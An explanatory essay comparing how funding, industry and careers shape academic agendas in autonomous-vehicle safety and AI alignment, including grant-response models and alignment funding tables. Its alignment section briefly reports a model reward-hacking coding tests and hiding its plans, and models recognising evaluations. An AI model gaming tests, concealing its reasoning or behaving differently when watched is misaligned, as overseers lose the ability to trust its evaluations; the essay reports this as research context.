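# How funding, companies and careers shape which AI safety problems academics study: autonomous driving and frontier AI alignment compared

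## The two fields and what it means for an agenda to diverge

Academics choose what they work on more freely than most people do, but some problems are easier to take up than others. A project needs money, may need vehicles, data or computing power that a company owns, and has to yield papers that a hiring committee will respect. A researcher's *research agenda* is the set of problems they work on over several years, as their papers, grants and stated plans show. An *institutional priority* is a problem that a funder, company, university, regulator or expert body has publicly asked people to work on. *Divergence* is a measurable gap between research agendas and a named institution's priorities, or between what researchers work on and what they say matters most.

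Driving safety research aims to make autonomous vehicles safe and to show that they are. Alignment research aims to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue intended goals and act within intended limits. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The two fields make a good comparison because both deal with machines that learned their behaviour from data, so engineers cannot simply read the rules the machines follow.

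### Driving safety research

*Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021) calls a vehicle autonomous when nobody, on board or watching remotely, has real-time responsibility for operating it. Few cars meet that definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* distinguishes driver-support functions, which many private cars have, from automation that reduces or removes the driver's responsibility, which is mostly available through particular services in a few US cities.

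Such a vehicle must first perceive its surroundings. Koopman's team at Carnegie Mellon University found that a widely used computer-vision system missed people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests. With a little visual noise added, the system failed through long stretches of video in which any human viewer would have seen the person. According to Koopman, a machine-learning system detects things that statistically resemble the people in its training data, so wheelchair users and others who seldom appear in that data are at higher risk.

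Rare situations are a related problem. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, UMTRI (2025), describes a "curse of rarity", in which dangerous events are too infrequent and varied for ordinary driving to provide enough examples. In November 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles after they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). A human driver would find neither situation unusual. The National Association of City Transportation Officials, NACTO (2025), had identified police hand signals as a weakness of these vehicles thirteen months earlier.

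The rarity of serious crashes also undermines the most obvious method of *validation*, which is to drive a lot and count crashes. Validation means gathering evidence that a system is safe enough in the conditions where people will use it. Waymo (2026) reports 5.4 million driverless miles in Atlanta without a crash that caused a serious or fatal injury. Typical human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over the same distance. If these crashes occur independently and at a constant rate, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would still have a probability of $e^{-1.2}$, or about 30%, of having none. Lowering that probability to 5% would take about 13.5 million miles without a serious crash.

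Waymo's pooled figures, which cover five areas and more than 220 million miles, are far stronger. They show 94% fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark, or about 3 for every 50 that human drivers would have had. But these figures reflect the particular roads and software that produced them. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. Each software update also changes the system being tested, and fixes themselves need to be validated. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA, began asking in November 2026 whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for its full deployment.

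No single test can show that an automated vehicle is safe, so engineers write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In the car industry, "acceptably safe" conventionally means free of unreasonable risk. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) points out that international rules require a safety argument before an authority approves an automated vehicle type. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) uses a United Nations regulation to show why testing alone is not enough. The regulation sets a following distance, which a test can check, but it also forbids any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. No finite list of tests can prove that a vehicle will avoid all such collisions, so the manufacturer has to argue that its scenarios cover what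 could reasonably be foreseen.

Another problem is the handover between driver and machine. At Level 3 automation, the car drives itself but may alert the person in the driver's seat to take over. That person may have stopped watching the road minutes earlier, and the alert is likely to come when the car is in a situation it cannot handle. A robotaxi has no such driver, but it still gets stuck and needs help from a person on site or working remotely. NACTO wants records of how often this happens and how long each vehicle takes to get moving again.

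### Alignment research

Alignment researchers start with a less clearly defined problem than autonomous driving researchers do, because nobody can write down in full what a general-purpose model ought to do. Tegmark, Mindermann, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals, if any, today's models have. In practice the field therefore studies behaviour, and uses "aligned" to mean roughly "behaves as intended".

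Specifying the intention is hard even for one person with one clear wish. Training rewards a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants, and a model can learn to maximise the stand-in instead, a failure called reward hacking. Tegmark and colleagues describe a model that, when given programming tasks, looked for weaknesses in the scoring, wrote "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving the problems. When the developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them.

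Supervision gets harder as models improve, because a person who cannot follow a long piece of work cannot easily judge it. Research on *scalable oversight* looks for ways for weaker overseers to check stronger systems, such as having two capable models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers increasingly use AI as the overseer, although nobody has verified that overseer's own alignment.

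Interpretability research studies a model's internals to work out how it represents things such as deception. Some frontier developers already use these techniques alongside their ordinary alignment tests. It is unclear whether the techniques beat simpler methods, and Casper and colleagues treat that as the main question for the subfield.

The remaining problem is testing for dangerous behaviour. Testers ask what a model *can* do, such as help with a cyberattack, and separately what it *tends* to do. Both are easy to underestimate, because the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. Tegmark and colleagues mention a system that gave bomb-making instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw testers discovered only after its release. A newer problem is that models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Casper and colleagues recount that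 Apollo Research, a company that evaluates models, saw this so often in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not offer reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

Driving researchers can compare crashes per mile with the human rate, although the miles accumulate slowly. Alignment researchers have no equivalent rate for a model that might behave well because it is being watched. They have still borrowed the safety case, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites both work on UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, and safety-case templates for frontier AI.

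### Institutional priorities are plural

It would be convenient if each field had one list of what matters. Each has several, and they pull against each other.

For driving, one example is the October 2025 statement by the Computing Community Consortium, which develops research visions for US computer scientists and brings them to funders. Griffin (2025) summarises it in *Accelerating Safe Automated Vehicle Deployment*. The consortium and its partner, the Computing Research Association, want better perception in snow, ice and high wind, and a national "Edge-Case Commons" where operators would share data on rare failures. They also want research on how automated vehicles deal with pedestrians and human drivers. Investigators should be able to reconstruct a vehicle's decisions after a crash, they argue, and there should be common systems for storing data and updating software. The summary does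 not rank these goals, and it does not list safety cases or the handover to a human driver.

The list's omission of safety cases is weak evidence that computer scientists think them unimportant, because the consortium was responding to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Research Ideas to Support Nationwide Automated Vehicle (AV) Deployment* (2025), and the Department had excluded vehicle safety topics that already fall within NHTSA's regulatory responsibilities. The list is also an odd "institutional" benchmark for academics' papers. Its authors include professors at four universities, who were telling a government department what research to support, so the comparison is partly between academics and other academics.

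Others answered the same question differently. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (AVIA, 2025) asked for regulatory waivers, pilot programmes and help in building a domestic supply chain for sensors. NACTO, which represents cities, asked for impartial research on jobs and on the land that vehicle depots take up. NACTO and UMTRI both want data collected, but of different kinds. NACTO wants data on disengagements, the moments when the system hands control to a human. UMTRI complains that California's existing disengagement reports reveal little about what happened, and would build a national registry around near misses instead. A doctoral thesis on disengagement records would therefore fit NACTO's priorities better than UMTRI's.

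The alignment document drew on a broader range of people and sources. More than 100 participants from 11 countries attended the Singapore meeting in April 2025. Before the meeting, an expert planning committee circulated a draft based on the *International AI Safety Report* and on research agendas from government institutes, academics and companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The organisers then revised it over several rounds of comments. The document sorts research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment, and it also has no ranking. Because company employees took part and the draft used company agendas, the document can't show what people outside industry want separately from what companies want, which is a bigger problem when company incentives are considered.

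Consensus also tends to leave out people who disagree about what the subject is. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe two communities that both claim the word "alignment". Safety researchers worry about deceptive models and catastrophe, while ethics researchers work on bias and present harm, and some of the latter think talk of catastrophe diverts money and attention. Roytburg and Miller analysed a co-authorship network and found that 83% of collaborations were within one community.

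The lists also change. In 2025, resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb AI failures and misuse, was a subsection of the control area, but Casper and colleagues made it a fourth main area in the 2026 edition. A research agenda that stays the same can therefore end up closer to the consensus or further from it.

### Three measures of divergence

The easiest measure to compute sets a topic's share of papers against its rank on a priority list. If $n_t$ of a field's $N$ papers concern topic $t$, the share is $n_t/N$. Order $k$ topics by share, put that order beside the institution's, and call the difference between a topic's two positions $d_t$. If there are no ties, Spearman's rank correlation summarises the agreement:

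$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_t d_t^2}{k(k^2-1)}$$

A rank correlation equals 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one reverses the other. It can show that a highly ranked topic attracts few papers, and whether the gap is growing. It needs a ranking, which neither priority document supplies, but surveys in which experts rank research areas can provide one.

Counting papers also involves choices that the final percentage doesn't show. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences. They kept the 6,442 (about 6%) that matched at least one of 216 hand-picked keywords and that a language model then classified as relevant. They categorised each paper by its balance of safety and ethics keywords. Such a count misses researchers who publish only preprints, or only on a company's website. Relabelling, which means describing existing work in a funder's vocabulary without much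 changing the work, would look like a real change of subject. Even the most important problem in a field may deserve few papers, perhaps because it needs one very expensive experiment or because nobody yet has a promising idea.

A different approach is to ask researchers what they would study if they were free to choose, and compare the answers with what they do study. This needs no institution's list, and it captures constraint as researchers feel it. But the question has to specify what they would be free of, because a person short of computing power and a person worried about tenure may report the same gap for unrelated reasons. Someone may also name a noble problem that they would never take up. Missing a real divergence seems at least as troublesome as reporting a false one. If an engineer moved into laser sensors fifteen years ago because a carmaker was paying, and now sincerely loves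 them, the survey would find no divergence even though money set the whole agenda. It would also miss anyone who gave up and left the field.

Tracking how research topics change when funding arrives or leaves comes closest to measuring cause. A simple before-and-after comparison will mislead if the whole field was already shifting, so it must include similar researchers who got no money. Suppose the share of papers on a topic rises from 10% to 30% among a grant's winners, and from 10% to 20% among similar researchers without the grant. The estimated effect of the grant is then 10 percentage points, not 20, provided that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Even a good estimate doesn't show whether the new topic was more valuable than the old one. It also misses slow influences with no start date, such as which problems a generation of students learned to find interesting.

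### Selection and influence

The proviso about the two groups causes most of the difficulty, because funders do not hand out money at random. A funder may choose researchers who already agree with it and who carry on as before (*selection*), or its funding may change what researchers do (*influence*). The records look the same in both cases, with funded researchers working on the funder's favourite topics.

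In its letter to the Department of Transportation, for example, UMTRI recommends a national registry of near misses and offers its own network of roadside sensors in Ann Arbor, which the Department funded, as a first node. Federal money may have turned Michigan's engineers towards near misses, or the Department may have picked them because they already cared about near misses. The letter fits both explanations equally well. Distinguishing them would require the institute's publications from before the first grant and, ideally, those of a rival that applied and lost.

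Divergence is not in itself a fault, whichever explanation is true. A priority list can include only problems that someone involved has already noticed, and Koopman said of failures like the one with high-visibility clothing that noticing them is the hard part. Casper and colleagues acknowledge something similar about their own field when they call research on AI's effects on society "greatly under-emphasized". An independent researcher who ignores the list may see what it lacks, or may just be attached to an old topic. We can't tell which from the size of the gap.

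## How targeted grants change what a researcher studies

A targeted call, in which a funder invites proposals on a topic it has chosen, is the most direct way for an institution to bring research closer to its priorities. It also attracts researchers who already study the topic. Whether it leads anyone else to take up the topic depends largely on how hard it would be for them to switch.

### Staying, relabelling or moving

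Suppose a call comes out on a topic near a researcher's own. The researcher can ignore it and stay put, or apply by relabelling the present work in the funder's vocabulary. Or the researcher can really move, and bear the *switching cost*: the time, equipment, skill and reputation that someone gives up by changing topic. In a simple model, each option is worth

$$U = pG - c + v$$

where $G$ is the size of the grant, $p$ the chance of winning it, $c$ the switching cost and $v$ the value the researcher places on working on that topic. Everything is in dollars, so $v$ means roughly how much money the researcher would give up to work on the topic. The researcher picks the option with the highest $U$.

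In an invented example, a researcher studies why car cameras fail in fog, and a funder offers $600,000 for research on how language models behave in situations unlike their training data. The researcher could keep applying for ordinary open grants. They could instead relabel the fog work as a general study of unfamiliar inputs and add one small experiment on a language model. Or they could move fields, which would mean retraining the whole lab to study language models.

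| Option (all numbers invented) | Grant | Chance of winning | Expected grant | Switching cost | Value of topic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | $300,000 | 20% | $60,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $110,000 |
| Relabel | $600,000 | 25% | $150,000 | $10,000 | $45,000 | $185,000 |
| Move | $600,000 | 40% | $240,000 | $120,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 |

Relabelling is the best option, and if the proposal succeeds, the funder gets more fog research under another name. Suppose the funder then recruits reviewers who know language models well, and the relabelled proposal's chance of success falls from 25% to 10%. Relabelling is now worth $95,000, which is less than staying. The researcher changes topic, although the grant is no bigger and they like fog research as much as before.

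Would more money have worked instead? Writing $M$ for moving and $R$ for relabelling, moving is better when

$$(p_M - p_R)\,G > (c_M - c_R) + (v_R - v_M)$$

With the original reviewers, the left side is $0.15G$ and the right side is $115,000, so the grant would have to exceed about $767,000. If the reviewers couldn't tell the two proposals apart, the left side would be zero and no grant of any size would lead this researcher to move rather than relabel, so a generous call with careless reviewing mostly changes how researchers describe their work.

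The model is crude because it counts the whole switching cost whether or not the grant arrives, although a sensible researcher would wait for the money before buying equipment. But it does show why selection is so hard to eliminate. The easiest applicants to attract are those who already work on the topic. Someone who already studies language models has no switching cost, so on the same numbers the call is worth $280,000 to that person, far more than to the fog researcher.

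### The price of a small change of direction

The switching cost is the hardest of these quantities to observe. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the Harvard Business School economist Kyle Myers inferred it from real decisions, using records from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH funds biomedical research in two main ways. In open competitions, scientists can propose almost anything within the agency's broad mission. In targeted calls, known as "requests for applications", the agency names the topic and sets money aside for it.

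Targeted grants are rarely very narrow. Myers recounts that after the Zika outbreak of 2016 and 2017, Congress asked for research on the virus, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader call for countermeasures against many pathogens. A broad call lets more researchers apply without changing much about what they study.

To measure how much a scientist would have to change, Myers compared texts. The method comes from an algorithm that finds related articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. It gives each topic $j$ in a document $x$ a weight, then multiplies the weights of topics that two documents share and adds up the results:

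$$w_{j,x} = \lambda_{j,x}\sqrt{\frac{1}{f_j}}, \qquad \mathrm{Sim}(a,b) = \sum_j w_{j,a}\,w_{j,b}$$

Here $\lambda_{j,x}$ rises with how often the topic occurs in the document, and $f_j$ is how common the topic is across all documents. Two documents that discuss a rare virus at length therefore get a higher score than two that mention something ordinary. Myers scored scientists' earlier publications against the objectives of each call and against the applications the scientists later wrote. Because the scores include unsuccessful applications, they capture attempts to change direction that never led to a paper.

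About 140,000 scientists could have entered these competitions. Myers examined some 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, of which about 5.5 in every 10,000 led to an application. Scientists expect a large call to attract many rivals, and some stay away for that reason, so simply comparing large and small calls would understate the effect of money on applications. To account for this, Myers first predicted each scientist's probability of applying from the call's features and its similarity to their work. Adding up everyone else's probabilities gave the number of rivals a scientist should expect. Myers then re-estimated the decision to apply with expected competition included.

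In one version of the analysis, increasing a call's total funding by one standard deviation added about 2.4 applications per 10,000 pairings before Myers allowed for competition, and about 4.1 afterwards. Making the call one standard deviation more similar to a scientist's past work added about 17.5. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Most of the response to a call comes from scientists whose own work already closely matches it.

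Myers used these two effects to calculate how much more funding it takes to get a scientist to change direction. For a scientist to be indifferent between an average next project and one that is a standard deviation closer to their past work, the average project has to offer about four times as much expected NIH funding. Expected funding, as in the choice model, is the grant multiplied by the chance of getting it. In the invented example, moving offers the fog researcher exactly four times the expected money of staying, which would offset about one standard deviation of change if the biomedical estimate applied.

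That is a fairly small change. Myers illustrates the scale with a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. The three possible next projects, each a standard deviation from its neighbour, are a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species, a vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus, and a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses. A layperson would call all of these virology.

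Myers's lecture slides *The Economics of Science* (2024) put the elasticity at about 0.1, meaning that a 1% increase in expected funding changes similarity by about 0.1%. The abstract of the 2018 working paper, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), instead gave the price as an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract doesn't include that figure, and the fourfold ratio is the better one to use.

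The terms of the grants also suggest that scientists are reluctant to change direction. Applications to targeted calls were less similar to the applicants' past work than open applications were, but they were more likely to win. Their first-year awards were also about 9% larger, or about 22% larger when Myers compared awards to the same scientist. If changing direction had no drawbacks, more scientists would apply to targeted calls until this advantage disappeared. The advantage that remains therefore measures how reluctant they are to switch.

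The switching cost may not be the only thing that puts them off, though. NIH staff told Myers that they use calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency has no active grants. A gap might exist because the topic is tedious or unpromising. Scientists would then want extra money to work on it even if switching were free, and this comparison would overstate the switching cost. Relabelling would bias the result the other way. If some of the measured movement is just scientists describing the same work differently, real movement costs even more than Myers estimated. It's hard to know which bias is larger.

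To find out whether winning a grant changes what scientists study, Myers needed to compare winners with losing applicants who were about as good. The NIH's rules help make this possible. Reviewers judge an application alongside others in the same branch of science, but it then competes for money with others in the same disease area, so of two applications of similar merit, one can be funded and the other rejected. Myers used an application's distance from being funded as an *instrument*, a variable that affects the chance of winning but should have no other effect on what the scientist does later. For targeted calls, one standard deviation of extra distance lowered the chance of winning by about 17 percentage points. The sample had 4,949 applications to targeted calls and 29,488 to open competitions.

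Winning a targeted grant significantly changed the direction of a scientist's work. Myers says the change lasts, but the analysis followed publications for only five years after the award decision. The NIH awards money in segments of up to five years, so some of these scientists may still have been spending the grant at the end of that period. The result is good evidence that winners changed what they studied, but weaker evidence that they would stay with the new topic without the grant.

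The redirected work doesn't seem to have been worse. Targeted grants led to at least as many publications as open ones. In the version of Myers's analysis with the most controls, winning either kind of grant raised by about 7% the average impact factor of the journals in which a scientist published. (An impact factor measures how often other papers cite a journal's articles.) The published abstract suggests that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, and that the benefit of this stronger applicant pool may more than offset the extra cost.

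### More money, or more years

A funder can also leave the topic open and change the grant's size or length. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large US research charity, extended its grants from five years to seven, arguing that researchers with stable support take more risks. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) tested this sort of reasoning by surveying US professors.

The survey was emailed to 131,672 people at about 150 of the country's largest research universities. Only 3.33% completed it, which left 4,175 usable responses from fields as far apart as medicine and history. Each professor imagined receiving a grant for any research project, with its size ($100,000 to $2 million) and duration (two to ten years) chosen at random. The professors then picked, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

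When professors picked two of five ways to use money that came with no conditions, 61% chose to expand their ongoing projects, 53% chose riskier projects, 36% chose to work faster, and 17% chose greater accuracy. Only 33% chose projects less related to their current work, below the 40% expected if everyone had picked at random. Larger grants made professors more interested in expanding their existing work and less interested in new directions.

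This fits the choice model fairly well. Funding that is available for any topic makes staying and switching topics more attractive by the same amount, so it gives nobody a reason to switch. It could still help researchers who have always wanted to switch but couldn't afford to, though the answers suggest they are a minority.

Longer grants increased willingness to take risks only among tenured professors. Myers told Nature in 2024 that for someone whose contract comes up for renewal every year, a ten-year grant matters less than performing well in the next year or two. All the effects were small. Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic 15 to 30% changed the probability of choosing a given strategy by only 1 to 2 percentage points.

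Myers and Tham also asked what the professors would trade for more time. They assumed that a grant of amount $A$ and duration $D$ is worth

$$v(A,D) = \alpha A^{\gamma}D^{1-\gamma}$$

to a researcher, and estimated $\gamma$ at about 0.8. Since $0.8/0.2 = 4$, a 1% increase in money is worth about as much as a 4% increase in duration. The average professor would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year. Myers and Tham conclude that the design of a grant matters more for who applies than for what the winners do.

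Because so few people responded, those who did may have been unusual. Myers and Tham had prepared for this by randomly varying the incentives and reminders. About 1.9% of people who got neither completed the survey, against 4.5% of those who got the most of both, and this variation let the researchers correct statistically for differences between eager and reluctant respondents. The respondents also resembled everyone else in their publication and grant records. I think it matters more that the grants were imaginary. Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington who has studied science funding, told Nature that it was unclear whether the small effects came from the survey's design or from scientists' attitudes to change. He also suggested that altering a single grant may do too little to change a scientist's overall incentives.

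### The scientists who would change "a lot"

A survey of scientists who received money in 2020 from Fast Grants, a scheme for funding Covid-19 research quickly, seems to point the other way. The scheme's organisers later asked them about their ordinary funding, and 78% said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints. The organisers, Patrick Collison, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Hsu, reported the figure in a June 2021 article, which Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution quotes in *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021). They called the number "far too high" and concluded that the grant system keeps some of the world's best scientists from pursuing the research agendas they think best.

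There were 81 respondents, so 78% is about 63 people. Chance could have moved the result by about nine percentage points in either direction, which would still leave a large majority. But all the respondents had applied to a new emergency scheme and won, and many had presumably dropped other work to study a new disease. Such researchers probably find it easier than most to switch topics, or have unusually strong feelings about ordinary grants, or both. The answers were also hypothetical, so respondents could say "a lot" without having to give up a postdoc or a half-finished experiment.

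It is also unclear what "a lot" refers to. A scientist might want to study a different disease, attempt a more ambitious version of the same project, or hire a technician with money that the rules reserve for equipment. Only the first would be a change of topic. A more useful question would have been what fraction of their grant money people would spend on a different subject.

Once we allow for that, the two surveys conflict less than they seem to. Myers and Tham offered professors new money on top of what they had, and most would have used it to enlarge existing projects. The Fast Grants organisers asked about removing the conditions on money scientists already had. A scientist could easily feel constrained by those conditions and still spend additional money on existing work. The 78% is decent evidence that successful biomedical scientists resent the conditions on their grants, but it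 is close to useless as an estimate of how many academics work on the wrong topic because of funders.

### From biomedicine to computer science

Almost all of this evidence comes from biomedicine or from academia as a whole, and neither driving safety research nor alignment research is much like biomedical lab work. Myers limits the claim about very large adjustment costs to "biomedical-like" science and to the scale at which the NIH was using calls for proposals.

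The obstacles that come from knowledge and reputation should also exist outside biomedicine. A researcher who changes topic has to learn which results to trust and persuade reviewers who don't know them. There is some evidence from physics. Gautheron (2023) found that physicists with diverse social capital (roughly, many kinds of useful connections) changed their interests more, while those with more powerful connections or stable institutional positions kept their agendas steadier. These connections mattered most for moves between distant areas. Myers also cites a study which found that after scientists died unexpectedly, researchers from neighbouring fields moved into their areas. Funders can pay for equipment more easily than they can supply colleagues or remove gatekeepers.

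Computer science most plausibly differs from biomedicine in its equipment costs. Myers notes that a single piece of biomedical lab equipment routinely costs more than $100,000. Someone who studies small language models can rent computing power, stop paying when the project ends, and reuse much of the code for the next topic. In the invented example, if moving cost less than $95,000 instead of $120,000, it would be the best choice even with the original, less expert reviewers. This advantage shrinks if the new topic needs a test vehicle or access to a frontier model, so a driving researcher with a sensor-equipped car may be closer to the biomedical case than an alignment researcher is.

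Topics also seem to change faster in machine learning than in biomedicine. A researcher loses less by abandoning a method that will be out of date in three years anyway, so it should take less grant money to redirect people. The effect might not last, because a researcher who switched topics easily once can easily switch again. It would also be harder to measure, because many unsuccessful applicants would drift towards a fashionable topic without a grant.

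Making it easy to switch topics doesn't eliminate relabelling. In the model, the choice depends on how much harder it is to switch than to relabel, and a word like "robustness" fits the fog project and the language-model project equally well. A call for alignment proposals that draws applicants from neighbouring parts of machine learning would therefore need reviewers who can tell what the applicants will actually do.

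A scientist who fails to win an NIH targeted call can revise the application and submit it to the open competition, but a computer scientist who writes a proposal for a one-off call may have nowhere else to send it. This makes trying a new topic riskier for the computer scientist than the grant's size suggests.

Switching costs also have a benefit. In his slides, Myers discusses a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which scientists put too much effort into technologies that pay now and too little into alternatives that might pay later. Switching costs counteract this by keeping some people in fields that happen to become valuable. If small grants were enough to move every computer scientist to this year's priority, nobody would be left working on the problems that become priorities next year.

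## Who pays for driving safety research and for alignment research

Academics in the two fields depend on different kinds of funder. Much of the philanthropic money for alignment research comes through one organisation, Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Driving research has no such donor, and carmakers and technology companies do much of it themselves. States and federal agencies support university centres and test sites.

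### Money for alignment research

Most of the figures below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund, which runs a website where donors publicly fund AI safety projects, compiles the bulletin from funders' statements, grant databases and some guesswork.

| Funder | Type | Amount and period | Share reaching universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Philanthropic | $409M in 2025; $1B expected in 2026 | Unknown |
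| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to donors, with its own funds | $60M in 2025; $200M expected in 2026 | Unknown |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Philanthropic | $35M in 2025; $64M expected in 2026 | Unknown |
| Macroscopic | Philanthropic | $30M in 2025; $100M expected in 2026 | Unknown |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pooled donations | About $15M in 2025; $40M expected in 2026 | Unknown |
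| Schmidt Sciences | Philanthropic | $10M in 2025; $20M expected in 2026 | Focuses on academics; exact share unknown |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 in 2025; $250M expected in 2026 | Unknown |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled donations | 2025 unknown; $100M expected in 2026 | Unknown |
| Lightcone Commons | Pooled donations | $0 in 2025; $45M expected in 2026 | Unknown |
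| Four smaller funders | Philanthropic | At least $7M in 2025; $33M expected in 2026 | Unknown |
| AI Safety Fund | AI companies and philanthropists | Over $10M since October 2023 | Includes universities; share unknown |
| NVIDIA | Company | Computing power worth $250M over five years, for UK research | Unknown |
| AI Forge | US government | About $1.5M per award for one year; total unknown | Universities lead the projects |
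| AI companies' own alignment teams | Company | Unknown | Unknown |

Governments also pay through the UK's Alignment Project and a US National Science Foundation safety programme.

The thirteen funders in Manifund's main list gave about $566 million in 2025, 72% of it from Coefficient. That share is rough because some money is counted twice, when funders give to one another, and some isn't for AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, for example, puts the AI share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants at 86%.

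The list may also miss a lot of donors. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024, which implies an AI total of $450 million to $750 million. Coefficient says it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical safety, security and field-building (training and supporting people to work on the problem). That would be only 22% to 37% of the total, although the $168 million seems to leave out policy work. Coefficient is the largest known funder by a wide margin, but its share of all the money may be below 72%.

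Coefficient Giving's own figure for 2025 is also lower than Manifund's. Coefficient reported $351 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building in a September 2026 post, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Manifund reached $409 million by adding up the 2025 grants that Coefficient's public database lists under the Navigating Transformative AI Fund ($324.3 million) and the GCR (global catastrophic risk) Opportunities Fund ($85.0 million).

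The two totals cover different things. Manifund's includes every grant in the second fund, and the fund's name suggests that some of them may have little to do with AI. It may also include policy grants that the funder's $351 million excludes. But the database is missing some grants, because the $351 million is more than the database shows for the whole AI fund, even though it seems to cover fewer kinds of work. The $58 million gap is therefore the net effect of extra grants that make Manifund's total too high and omissions that make it too low. The database's totals also change over time. Its 2025 total for the GCR fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million in two weeks last September, apparently because Coefficient changed the dates or categories of some grants.

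Neither figure is a good measure of alignment research alone. The closest measure is in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), which reports $157 million for technical AI safety in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. If the broader totals include these sums, technical research rose from 27% to 45% of the funder's safety, security and field-building money in one year.

### How much reaches universities

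The largest grants named in Coefficient's September post all went to organisations outside universities. Coefficient gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of models that might work against their developers, is to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to get $68 million over three years.

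Two university grants are much smaller than Redwood's. Professors at Waterloo and Carleton, in Canada, received $412,500 over two years for work on AI agents, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). A copy of a grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Research on AI Safety and Computational Complexity Theory* lists $1.65 million over three years for Scott Aaronson's group at the University of Texas at Austin. Redwood's grant is worth at least $35 million a year, about 64 times the annual value of Aaronson's and 170 times that of the Canadian one.

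We can't estimate universities' share of funding from these few grants, because funders publicize their biggest grants and universities publicize whatever they get. The grants do suggest that universities could receive a large share of the number of grants but a small share of the money. Coefficient made more than 200 technical safety grants in 2025, so the average was below $785,000. Aaronson's grant was about twice that and the Canadian grant about half, so neither was unusually small.

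Some money also reaches academics indirectly. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, says in *Grantmaking* that it uses $12 million from Open Philanthropy to support academics and independent researchers, including Nicholas Tomlin at the University of California, Berkeley. A record of Coefficient's grants would show that money going to a non-profit, so tracing it would mean following each grant to the person who finally spends it.

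Coefficient now looks mainly outside universities for large projects, but it didn't always. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2016 grant that founded a research centre around Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist. Coefficient now wants organisations that can spend much more money soon, and encourages them to budget for computing power and for salaries that compete with AI companies'. It is probably easier for a non-profit than for a university department to triple its staff or pay a new researcher more than a professor.

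Unlike most of the larger funders, Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, focuses on academics. Its 2025 programme gave a little over $10 million to 27 projects, or about $370,000 each. Ohio State's faculty have won $500,000 for one three-person project and $92,364 for another, according to the university's *Event Recap*. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists set up, makes grants of a similar size. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists eleven recipients, including the California Institute of Technology, that share just over $5 million.

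Coefficient's billion dollars therefore overstates how much its grants can directly influence professors. Most professors will never be offered a budget close to Redwood's, and a $400,000 grant competes with ordinary government grants.

### Money for driving safety research

Total spending on driving safety research is much harder to calculate, because few funders label the money "driving safety". A National Science Foundation programme on cyber-physical systems, machines that combine computing with physical parts, can pay for research on cars, pacemakers or power grids, and a university transport centre may study buses. Companies have little reason to separate the cost of making a car safe from the cost of making it drive at all.

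| Source of money | Type | Amount and period | Share reaching universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation, cyber-physical systems | US government | Unknown | Unknown |
| Department of Transportation university centres | US government | Unknown | Universities run the centres; exact share unknown |
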